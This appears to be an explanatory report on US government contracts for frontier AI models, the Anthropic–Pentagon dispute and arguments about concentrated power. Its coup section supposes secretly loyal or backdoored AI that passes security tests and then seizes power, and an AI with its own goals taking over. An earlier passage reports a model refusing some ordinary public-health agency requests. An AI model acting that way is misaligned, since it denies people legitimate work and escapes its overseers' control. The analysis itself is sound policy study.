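# Government contracts for frontier AI models and the concentration of power

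## What are these contracts, and what is said against them?

Government contracts for frontier AI models let public agencies use the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which private companies build and own. The practice has gone furthest in the United States. In 2024 the Department of Defense, commonly called the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's model Claude "in connection with various military operations", according to an appeals court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Several companies now have agreements to run their models on the department's classified networks. Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, under an executive order from President Trump, though only Congress can change its legal name.

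Criticism of these contracts is mainly about two kinds of concentration. The first is among suppliers, where a few firms hold most of the capability or most of the government's business. The second is in the executive, where the president and the agencies hold capability that legislatures, courts and the public cannot match or check. Reducing one can increase the other. If the Pentagon spreads its orders over eight companies, it depends less on each of them but may end up with more capability than before.

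### The models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that train these models are called laboratories, though they are large commercial firms. The four that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI (now part of SpaceX), which makes Grok.

These products are large language models. They learn patterns from very large bodies of text and produce answers that resemble a person's, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A model with access to software tools can act as an agent and carry out tasks without step-by-step direction. The court also noted that a model's responses can diverge from the goals of the people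 who trained it, and that the risk grows when the model acts with little supervision.

Agencies often get a special version of a model. Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used since March 2025, is a set of models for national security customers. Its terms are looser than those of the commercial product and permit, for instance, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. A buyer might want a special version because the commercial one can refuse its requests. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic and its partners had to resolve the problem.

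### Three ways to buy access

The simplest contracts are direct purchases. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to CDAO (2025), the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows", chains of tasks that a model carries out largely by itself. Civilian agencies can buy through the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing body. In August 2025 it agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

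An agency can also get both the model and the machines that run it from a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. Google sells its Gemini for Government products through its own cloud business. The large cloud providers Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have signed agreements with the Pentagon for its classified networks.

The remaining route is for the government to get the model as part of a contractor's product. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) described an early case, in which Palantir, a data-analysis company with many defence customers, offered Claude within one of its systems, which ran on Amazon's cloud. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, a data platform that troops use in operations, also has AI models built into it. Some contractors use a model such as Claude to write the software they sell to the government, in which case the finished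 product doesn't contain the model.

Counting only the contracts between agencies and laboratories therefore misses much of the use. The extent of that use became clear when the Pentagon set out to remove Claude in 2026. By then the model was deeply embedded in the systems of the military and other vendors, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), and after about six months officials estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models.

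Most Pentagon staff encounter these models on GenAI.mil, an internal website for unclassified work that is open to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It launched with only Gemini. The site added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026), and their first uses include planning, logistics and travel forms.

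### Classified networks

The US government sorts sensitive information into three main levels, confidential, secret and top secret, according to DW. A classified network is a government computer network cleared for secret information. The Pentagon grades the cloud environments that hold its data by Impact Level. GenAI.mil operates at Level 5, the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 covers secret data. The Pentagon's announcements also use the term Level 7 for the level above that, though Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the term is only semi-official.

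A company needs official approval before it can work at these levels. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon's security agency cleared it for top secret projects. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that it was also the first laboratory to put its models on classified networks. For some time the Pentagon had no alternative to Anthropic's models on those networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading laboratory changes from month to month.

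In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI at Levels 6 and 7. According to the War Department, they are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies are in different businesses; NVIDIA designs chips, for example, while Reflection is a start-up that builds open-source models. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight had contracts while others were still settling the details. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was already using tools from OpenAI and SpaceX.

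Once a model is running on such a network, its maker may be unable to see how it is used. The U.S. District Court found that Anthropic has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses Claude. A monitor inside Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

### The form of the contract

An ordinary federal purchase follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook with standard terms and oversight requirements. An other transaction agreement is a flexible contract outside that regulation, often for a prototype. Officials and the company start with a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate the terms, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Congress first allowed these agreements in 1989, for the Pentagon's advanced research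 agency, and later extended them to the whole department.

The Pentagon may use this type of agreement for a prototype if the project meets any one of four legal conditions. One is that a "nontraditional" defence contractor takes part. This category has little to do with size, and GAO classes Microsoft as nontraditional in its figures. The law also defines a prototype broadly enough to include a new military application of a commercial technology, which fits a chatbot adapted for soldiers fairly well. If the company won the prototype agreement in a competition and completes the work, the Pentagon can give it the follow-on production work without a second competition.

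Other transaction agreements appeal to the government because they can speed up awards and attract firms that do not normally sell to it. Such firms complain of slow awards, disputes over intellectual property and special accounting systems, and these agreements can spare them much of this. But the government gives up some protection. GAO warns of reduced accountability and transparency, and Pentagon officials told its auditors that standard contracts give them a better view of a contractor's costs. Of 18 weapon programmes that GAO examined, ten planned to return to a standard contract once production began.

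In March 2025 the defence secretary made other transaction agreements the default for the Pentagon's software programmes. CDAO said it had used its own acquisition authority for the July 2025 awards to the four laboratories, but it did not name the type of contract.

Reports about these deals often confuse a contract's ceiling, which is the most it could ever pay, with its obligations, which are the money the government has committed so far. The ceiling can be far higher. The Army once gave Microsoft an agreement for augmented-reality headsets worth up to $21.9 billion, then cut back both the programme and the award.

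The terms on use have caused more conflict than the money. Usage limits are contract terms in which a laboratory forbids certain uses of its model. An any-lawful-use clause does the reverse and lets the government use the model for every purpose the law allows. When Anthropic would not give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons, the Pentagon answered with a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which excludes its products from them. Two courts have since reached opposite results, under two different statutes, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit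 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

### Timeline to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | US defence and intelligence agencies begin using Claude. | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| November 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon offer Claude to those agencies at Impact Level 6. | Axios |
| 14 July 2025 | The Pentagon announces awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. | CDAO |
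| December 2025 | The Pentagon launches GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini. | Vincent |
| 9 January 2026 | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an any-lawful-use clause into Pentagon contracts for AI services. | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| 27 February to 3 March 2026 | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth designates the company a supply chain risk. | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
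| 1 May 2026 | The Pentagon announces classified-network agreements with seven companies; Oracle joins later the same day. | Washington Examiner; Breaking Defense |
| 27 August 2026 | A federal court in San Francisco strikes down the designation under one law. | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| 25 September 2026 | An appeals court in Washington upholds the designation under another law, by two votes to one. | Defense News |
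| 13 October 2026 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case; the request is still pending on 20 November. | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse; Morse |

### Four claims against the contracts

- Public business entrenches a few firms. A laboratory that already has its clearances, and a finished prototype, can collect the next award while newcomers are still waiting for approval.
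- The executive gains capability that nobody can check. Agencies acquire new means of surveillance and force, and neither the legislature nor the courts nor even the supplier can see what they do with them.
- Secrecy prevents the public from judging. The news site The Intercept had to sue for the records behind Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), and only that lawsuit brought out the military's wish for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", the subject of Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).
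- Companies that depend on government, and governments that depend on those companies, shape the rules to suit each other. Critics point to the laboratories' lobbying over AI law, including over preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law on the same matter.

### Two replies

Defenders first answer that elected officials, not companies, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool, because voters can remove a president but not an AI laboratory's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made this case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court. Thayer argued that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but cannot build itself into military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical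 technology creates a risk for commanders even if it doesn't intend to.

Amodei has publicly agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. It is still in dispute whether a supplier may refuse in advance to sell for particular uses, and whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit. On the second point, Anthropic argued to the Pentagon that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

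The other reply is that if the laboratories refused to supply governments, they would still have the capability, answerable to their owners, and rival states would keep building their own. Amodei wrote of the need to use AI to defend democracies and "to defeat our autocratic adversaries". OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) similarly argued that the people who defend the country should have the best tools available, and that AI with proper safeguards can help deter adversaries. The Pentagon calls American leadership in AI indispensable to national security.

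All three have an interest in these contracts, as sellers or as the buyer, so their argument needs testing but shouldn't be dismissed for that reason. It supports supplying the government but doesn't settle the terms. Amodei made it in the same statement in which Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon the unrestricted access it had asked for.

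## Why might AI concentrate power in a way that other military purchases do not?

A government that buys fighter aircraft also needs pilots, mechanics and officers, and each of them can refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist about it. AI differs from most weapons because it can do the work of the people they require. Nuclear weapons also let one person order the use of enormous force, but a government can't police a city with them. An AI system that monitors messages and video and steers drones is useful against both a foreign army and a government's own citizens.

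The argument that this concentrates power has four steps:

1. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse.
2. Capable AI can do the work of soldiers, analysts and officials.
3. Whoever controls the AI therefore needs fewer people to agree.
4. If a government deploys such AI without new checks to replace the old ones, control passes to a few.

AI can reduce the number of people needed for a military task, and with it the chance that someone will expose an unlawful order. Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says in the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that 20 people using Project Maven, the Pentagon's video-analysis programme, now do what once took 2,000. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of either size receives an unlawful order and each member has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it. The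 chance that everybody stays silent is about 14% in the unit of 2,000 and 98% in the unit of 20. These figures are not a forecast, because real people influence one another, so one refusal can set off many more, or fear can silence a whole unit. But they show why the size of the staff matters even if most people obey.

### Three routes to a coup

The main statement of the argument is *AI-enabled coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. They consider how a small group, or even one person, could use sufficiently advanced AI to seize power illegally, including in an established democracy.

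AI could concentrate power most directly by being loyal to one leader. A president or general who wants to stage a coup today has to persuade some soldiers to take part and many others to stand aside. If AI systems that obey whoever is at the top have replaced those soldiers, the leader needs neither group. Nobody has to tamper with the systems if they already follow the chain of command and have no duty to refuse unlawful orders.

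A subtler danger is that a person who controls a model's training could make it secretly loyal to them while it appears to serve its customers. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. If AI systems help to design their successors, they could also pass on a hidden loyalty.

AI could also concentrate power through exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few officials or company executives might be the only people able to use AI with superhuman skill in cyberattacks, weapons design, persuasion or planning. They could build on that advantage until they were able to seize power, without needing an automated army at the start.

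Contract terms that guard against one of these routes can make another easier. Giving the government more control over a model may protect an agency from a disloyal supplier, but it also makes it easier for a president to use the model for personal ends. Leaving control with the supplier has the opposite effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that outsiders might capture an automated military through backdoors or cyberattacks, so even a government with no bad intentions could build a military that others use to overthrow it.

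How much AI would change the risk of a coup depends on what prevents coups now. The interview in Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, begins with how people stage coups without AI. Successful coups are rare in established democracies, and the argument that AI raises the risk requires the need for human cooperation to be a large part of the reason. If the main reasons are other factors, such as wealth or a long habit of elections, AI raises the risk by less.

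### Concentration without a coup

According to research reviewed in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), democracies now decline more often through elected leaders gradually extending their own powers than through overthrow. How a lawful government might use AI between elections is therefore at least as important to assessing government AI contracts as the chance of a coup.

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, about a month before President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The essay names four tools that tend to favour autocracy: fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda and AI advice on strategy. Current autocracies depend on people to carry out repression, and there are limits to how inhumane many people are willing to be. Automated systems would not have those limits.

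Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat and democracies with advanced AI second. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop their armed forces and intelligence agencies from turning against their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government could get around these safeguards. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that they would have too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

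The essay also explains why existing law might not prevent this. Recording everything people say on street corners would probably not violate the US Constitution. This hardly mattered until now, because no agency could have listened to all the recordings. AI could transcribe them and combine them into a picture of most citizens' attitudes and loyalties.

Critics had reasons to distrust Anthropic. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that some accused the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others pointed to its Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, whose software helps the US immigration service track migrants. Amodei ranks AI companies last, below autocracies that merely have large data centres. Readers may want to discount that placement because he runs an AI company, but this doesn't affect his point about street-corner recordings.

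Rozenshtein describes how the American presidency in particular could gain from AI. The first four changes extend what a president can do:

- **Emergency powers.** AI makes cyberattacks and similar threats more frequent, and courts usually defer to presidents in an emergency. If the threat never ends, the emergency powers may not end either.
- **Perfect enforcement.** Agencies have too few staff to pursue every violation, so they choose. With AI they could pursue all of them.
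- **Information dominance.** The government can publish as much as it likes, since the constitutional protection of free speech does not limit the government's own speech. AI makes a flood of tailored messages cheap.
- **Secrecy.** Even the designers of an AI system cannot fully explain its decisions, and classification then hides the system from outsiders. Rozenshtein takes the term "double black box" for this from the law professor Ashley Deeks.

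Finally, AI could change who makes decisions. The US executive branch employs millions of people, more than any president can supervise. An AI system that applies the president's preferences to each decision could make it possible to supervise them all for the first time.

Even lawful uses of AI could concentrate power by making perfect enforcement possible. Congress set harsh penalties for many offences on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor cases. If a president used an AI system to find everyone who has overstayed a visa and start a case against each of them, he or she would be applying the law as Congress wrote it, but the result would be far more severe than Congress intended. A contract clause allowing any lawful use would not prevent this.

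In an October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein argued that existing tools, or those of the next few years, could do all of this. His legal reasoning is careful, but his American scenarios are hypothetical. His evidence of actual practice comes mostly from China, including leaked documents about GoLaxy, a company whose software monitors millions of posts a day and responds with tailored propaganda.

### Would people have refused?

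People often obey terrible orders. American soldiers killed civilians at My Lai and abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib, and the Supreme Court upheld the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War. If human conscience is such a weak check on power, replacing it with software may remove little protection.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) also discusses My Lai and Abu Ghraib, but as abuses that the public learned of only because insiders spoke up. The same was true of the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Human staff who fail to prevent an abuse can still expose it, which makes it possible to punish those responsible and stop the next one. Developers will build government AI to keep secrets, so officials may come to prefer it for their most controversial work.

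Unlike software, human officials also have reasons to refuse illegal orders. The law protects them from being fired for refusing to break it, and prosecutors under a later president may charge them if they break it. They also have political and moral commitments. O'Keefe and colleagues see no reason to expect any of this from an AI system unless the law requires it.

A more awkward objection is that officials can also resist lawful orders. Voters elect a president to carry out a programme, and civil servants who delay it are not obviously defending democracy. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, recalls that the bureaucracy was very hard to govern. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an AI-enabled government could be more efficient and more responsive to voters, and some of the three would give AI an expansive role. The argument still holds, but more narrowly. If a government automates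 its work without distinguishing bureaucratic friction that protects liberty from friction that only wastes time, it will lose both.

It is also possible that courts and statutes restrain presidents more than reluctant staff do. The Supreme Court has blocked presidents even in wartime, as when it stopped Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952. Rozenshtein disagrees, and DiNapoli (2026), in a response to the lecture, quotes the claim that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". That claim is too strong given the steel case, but a court does need time to act and officials who will obey its ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI could complete a large operation before any judge could halt it, leaving the victims to seek compensation afterwards.

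### Can AI do the work?

Institutions absorb new technology slowly, and armies and ministries are slower than most. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people reorganised their work around them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects.

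The US government's record is mixed. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch. The federal inventory of April 2026 listed 3,611 uses of AI, 1,818 of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. An entry may be a system that thousands of people rely on or a small trial, so the total does not show how much human work AI has replaced. The Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work from Claude to other models in about six months. That is fast for a government department, although swapping one model for another is much easier than replacing staff.

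Slow adoption gives legislatures valuable time to act, but it offers less protection than it seems to, because a leader who wants more control doesn't need to automate the whole government. Automating surveillance, cyber operations and the selection of people to investigate might be enough, and AI already saves a great deal of labour in these tasks. Kapoor and colleagues regard institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform.

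Current models are also unreliable. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do where success is easy to check and what it can do on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents conduct research without a fixed goal, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Governing a country is among the most open-ended tasks, so this makes a near-term coup that depends on AI to run the state much less likely.

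A leader who uses AI for repression has much less reason to worry about its errors. If a system wrongly puts a thousand people on a list of suspected opponents, the mistake harms them rather than the leader. Such errors may even make the list more frightening, because nobody can be sure of staying off it.

Human supervisors may not catch an AI system's errors. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, cites earlier research showing that people who monitor automated systems can lose track of the situation and find it harder to intervene. Under the time pressure of military operations, their oversight may be "more formal than meaningful".

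Unreliable AI would also endanger the plotters. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, since they could not easily call on other people to control it. A system with its own goals could then take power for itself. That risk would deter a prudent plotter, but many plotters in history have been reckless.

### Could the AI refuse instead?

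The argument that fewer people need to agree when AI does the work assumes that the AI obeys, but its makers could train it to refuse some requests. Anthropic has published what it calls a constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. According to a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If that training worked and agencies used the model, it would restore some of the check on power that is lost when AI replaces people who could refuse.

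There are two problems with relying on a model to refuse wrongful orders. First, the document applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic says that some models it builds for specialised uses do not fully fit it. Second, government buyers tend to want fewer refusals, as the military did from OpenAI, sometimes for innocent reasons. It is hard to remove only the unwarranted refusals, so a model changed at the buyer's request may also stop refusing wrongful orders.

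The other difficulty is who would choose the model's principles. An article in Lawfare points out that a constitution normally limits rulers to protect the people they rule, and that Anthropic wrote its own for a different purpose. If a company trains a model to refuse what the company considers illegitimate, it moves a political judgment from thousands of officials to a small, unelected staff. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could set the limits instead, and raise the possibility of government AI that automatically complies with court orders or reports abuses to Congress. These are still research questions, and how much anyone can check on a classified network is a separate problem.

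### Is concentrated force new, and would private control be better?

By a common definition, a state already holds a monopoly on legitimate force in its territory, which raises the question of what more AI could concentrate.

The state's monopoly on force belongs to an institution, and in a democracy many people have to cooperate to use it. Some states also divide their armed forces so that no single commander can seize power, a practice known as counterbalancing. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* applies this practice to computer systems and concludes that dividing AI capability helps only if no single group can disable every means of recovery. By that standard, several models from rival companies would offer little protection if the same few officials could switch off or redirect them all.

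The same paper describes a less visible way for officials to lose control. They might keep the formal authority to sign every decision while automated systems determine which options they see. The people who configure those systems, some of whom may work for a supplier, could then have the real influence.

Private control is the obvious alternative, and it may be worse. A laboratory's executives answer to owners and boards. Amodei admits that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for AI companies, which could, for example, use their products to manipulate their enormous numbers of users. But the companies lack a state's legitimacy and machinery, so much of what an AI autocracy requires would be illegal for them or at least very suspicious. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a more pessimistic forecast. It argues that advantages in data and computing power reinforce themselves,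 so a few corporations could end up controlling systems that people need in order to take part in society. The contracts can show whether government business is in fact helping a few firms extend their lead.

Spreading the capability widely also has dangers. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* calls Anthropic's approach "overconfident and unbalanced" because it focuses on the risks of centralisation and neglects those of decentralisation and of a state too weak to act. Amodei similarly worries that people might use AI to make biological weapons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentration nor decentralisation is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts disaster from concentration has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

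I take that last requirement to be the right one for these contracts.

A government's AI capability can be judged by whether legislators, judges or voters could still reverse a bad use of it, rather than by how much the government holds. By that test, the case against private control is a good reason for governments to have frontier models, but not to have them without checks.

### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

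President Trump gave the simplest version of the rivalry argument when he told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes the speech as an example of language that distorts the public's understanding of AI and misdirects policy. Amodei's essay contains most of a more careful version of the argument.

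Amodei argues that democracies must arm themselves with AI. His argument begins with China, which is second only to the United States in AI, is the country most likely to overtake it, and already uses AI to watch its citizens, including in the repression of the Uyghurs. Defending against AI-designed drones or cyberattacks will require AI of similar strength. Each generation of AI can also help build the next, so a country that gets ahead may become very hard to catch. If democracies stopped developing AI, autocracies would carry on, and nobody has a way to make them stop.

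The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a lead of a few months could become permanent. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they want to measure it before basing policy on it. A democracy can accept some delay for the sake of oversight if a short lead never becomes permanent, but even a brief delay might be harmful if it does. Much of the disagreement about restraint is over whether this will happen, which nobody can yet settle.

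Winning an AI race would not be enough to prevent repression at home. Amodei accepts that several powers with equally strong AI might each repress their own people, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A military balance protects governments from one another, but it does not protect citizens from their own government.

A country can also keep a lead without loosening its rules at home. Amodei first recommends selling China no advanced chips, chip-making tools or data centres, because China is several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity. Supporters of such sales reply that they spread American technology around the world. Rozenshtein's account of the Chinese company DeepSeek is a better reason to doubt Amodei's recommendation. DeepSeek's models showed in 2025 that Chinese researchers could match Western performance, often at a fraction of the cost, so a chip shortage may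 hold China back less than Amodei hopes.

Rozenshtein is more concerned that officials could use the race as an excuse, saying that Congress is too slow, that transparency helps the enemy and that deliberation is a luxury. They could keep using this excuse indefinitely because the competition has no end date.

Other governments have made different arrangements. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral AI, a French laboratory, to run its models on French infrastructure. Britain's Ministry of Defence contracted with Google, an American company, in September 2025 for a secure cloud with AI services. In China, DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, the numbers that make a trained model work, so the armed forces can run them without the company's permission and there is little it could withhold.

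Whether restraint would help China depends on what a democracy gives up. A democracy could lose its lead if it stopped building frontier models altogether, or stopped supplying them to its armed forces, but banning mass surveillance of its own citizens would barely weaken it against a foreign army. Amodei draws the line roughly there and would allow every use of AI for national defence except those that make a democracy more like its autocratic adversaries.

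Autonomous weapons are the hard case because they are militarily useful but also reduce, more than any other tool, the number of people whose consent a leader needs. Less autonomous versions have already been valuable to Ukraine, and a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Amodei asks for great caution rather than a ban, and for oversight that might include branches of government other than the executive.

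## How can a claim about concentration be tested?

"The Pentagon is taking over AI" could mean that the department buys most of what AI laboratories sell, that it can tell them what to build, or that it has better models than anyone else. Evidence for one meaning may be irrelevant to the others, so two people can argue about the sentence indefinitely without either having to concede.

### What a testable claim contains

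Anyone can test a claim about concentration if it names five things:

1. who gains power
2. which capability they gain
3. the mechanism by which they gain it
4. what would have happened otherwise
5. who bears the cost

One testable version of the takeover claim is that senior Pentagon officials can now use frontier models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, because they have enough suppliers to replace one that refuses. In 2025 they depended on Claude, whose terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The labs therefore lose their say over how the military uses their models, and Americans may lose some protection from surveillance.

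Each part of this could turn out to be wrong. If the replacement models refuse the same requests as Claude, the mechanism doesn't work. If the law already forbids everything that Anthropic's terms forbade, the officials have gained very little. If they never use their new freedom, it has not harmed the public so far, although the risk remains. None of these findings would disprove the vague version of the claim.

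A claim about concentration can easily omit the date it compares the present with, and that date can decide the answer. Officials have far more capability than in 2023, before the agencies began using Claude. Compared with 2025, the bigger change is in who can limit its use. A critic who compares the present with 2023 is objecting to military AI itself, and one who compares it with 2025, to the new terms.

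A claim about concentration has to identify a harm, because power can shift without harming anyone. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the consequences of concentration depend partly on whether people can still contest decisions. A critic should therefore be able to say who has become less able to object.

### Indicators for each kind of concentration

Concentration among suppliers, concentration in the executive, and the gap between the models available to the government and those available to the public each need a separate test. The same five indicators can be used in all three tests, but they measure something different in each.

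| Indicator | Among suppliers | In the executive | Between government and public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market shares | Each firm's share of the work or the payments | The share of government AI use that one office controls | The share of the best models' computing capacity that goes to government |
| Exclusive access | Whether only one firm has the clearances | Whether Congress and the courts have comparable models | Whether agencies have models that the public cannot get, and for how long |
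| Power to refuse | Whether one firm's refusal would stop the work | Whether anyone outside the executive can block a use | Whether officials can delay or prevent a public release |
| Ability to switch | How long an agency needs to replace a supplier | Whether a supplier can afford to lose the government's business | Whether the public has an equally good alternative |
| Outside inspection | Whether auditors can see prices and shares | Whether legislators and judges can see how agencies use the models | Whether independent researchers can test the government's versions |

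A change that reduces one kind of concentration can increase another. If the Pentagon can switch suppliers easily, no supplier has much power over it, but officials can also bypass a supplier that objects.

The removal of Claude is a rare chance to measure how long switching takes. On 6 March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion. The deadline was 2 September. On 10 September, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. On that schedule, replacing the Pentagon's only supplier for classified work would take nearly seven months, about four weeks longer than ordered. It is unclear whether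 Michael meant 90% of systems, users or computing time.

Government users can have better or worse access to AI than the public. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (May 2026) said that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model, which the public could not yet get. But one US official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. Because a secretive agency may be ahead of the public while most officials are behind it, a claim about this gap should specify the office, the model and the date.

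### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

The usual measure of concentration among suppliers is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the shares before adding them gives large firms extra weight. One supplier with the whole market scores 100², or 10,000. Eight equal suppliers have 12.5% each and score 8 × 12.5², or 1,250. If one of the eight has 60% and the other seven split the rest equally, at about 5.7% each, the score is 3,600 for the leader plus about 229 for the others, or roughly 3,830.

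Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal firms that would produce it, as Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains.

| Market | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 10,000 | 1 |
| Three equal suppliers | 3,333 | 3 |
| Four equal suppliers | 2,500 | 4 |
| Eight equal suppliers | 1,250 | 8 |
| Eight suppliers, one with 60% | about 3,830 | 2.6 |

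US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, according to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. A market with eight suppliers crosses that threshold when the leader has a share of about 34% and the other seven have equal shares. The authorities raised the threshold to 2,500 in 2010 and lowered it to 1,800 in 2023. Covington (2025) reported that the Trump administration had kept the 2023 guidelines.

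The authorities use the threshold to judge mergers. They presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the market above 1,800 and raises the score by more than 100 points, but the companies can try to rebut that presumption. The Congressional Research Service (2024) was uncertain whether courts would give market structure as much weight as the authorities do. A high score doesn't make a government purchase unlawful, but it is a reasonable measure of how much the government depends on a few firms.

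The shares on the Pentagon's classified networks are not public, so nobody outside the government can calculate the real score. When shares are hard to measure, the guidelines allow the authorities to count the significant competitors instead.

The concentration score depends on which companies are counted as competitors. Michael described the Pentagon's classified suppliers as a mix of open-source firms, companies with proprietary models and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. If the market is for proprietary frontier models, the main competitors among the eight suppliers are OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, and three equal shares give a score of 3,333. Including Reflection's open-source models lowers the score to 2,500. Both figures are well above 1,800, whereas eight equal suppliers would score 1,250. The narrower markets are more informative here, because an agency that loses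 its model cannot replace it with infrastructure from a company such as Oracle.

The score also depends on what the shares measure. Akimitsu calculated about 1,150 for the use of frontier models on OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to many different models. Grouping the organisations that produce frontier models by country gave more than 5,000, because so many are in the United States or China. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted business relationships between companies and got the equivalent of only 360 for AI models. It noted that revenue shares would probably give a higher figure. The paper still called the supply chain highly concentrated, partly because the top 10% of companies accounted for about 80% of relationships, weighted by strength.

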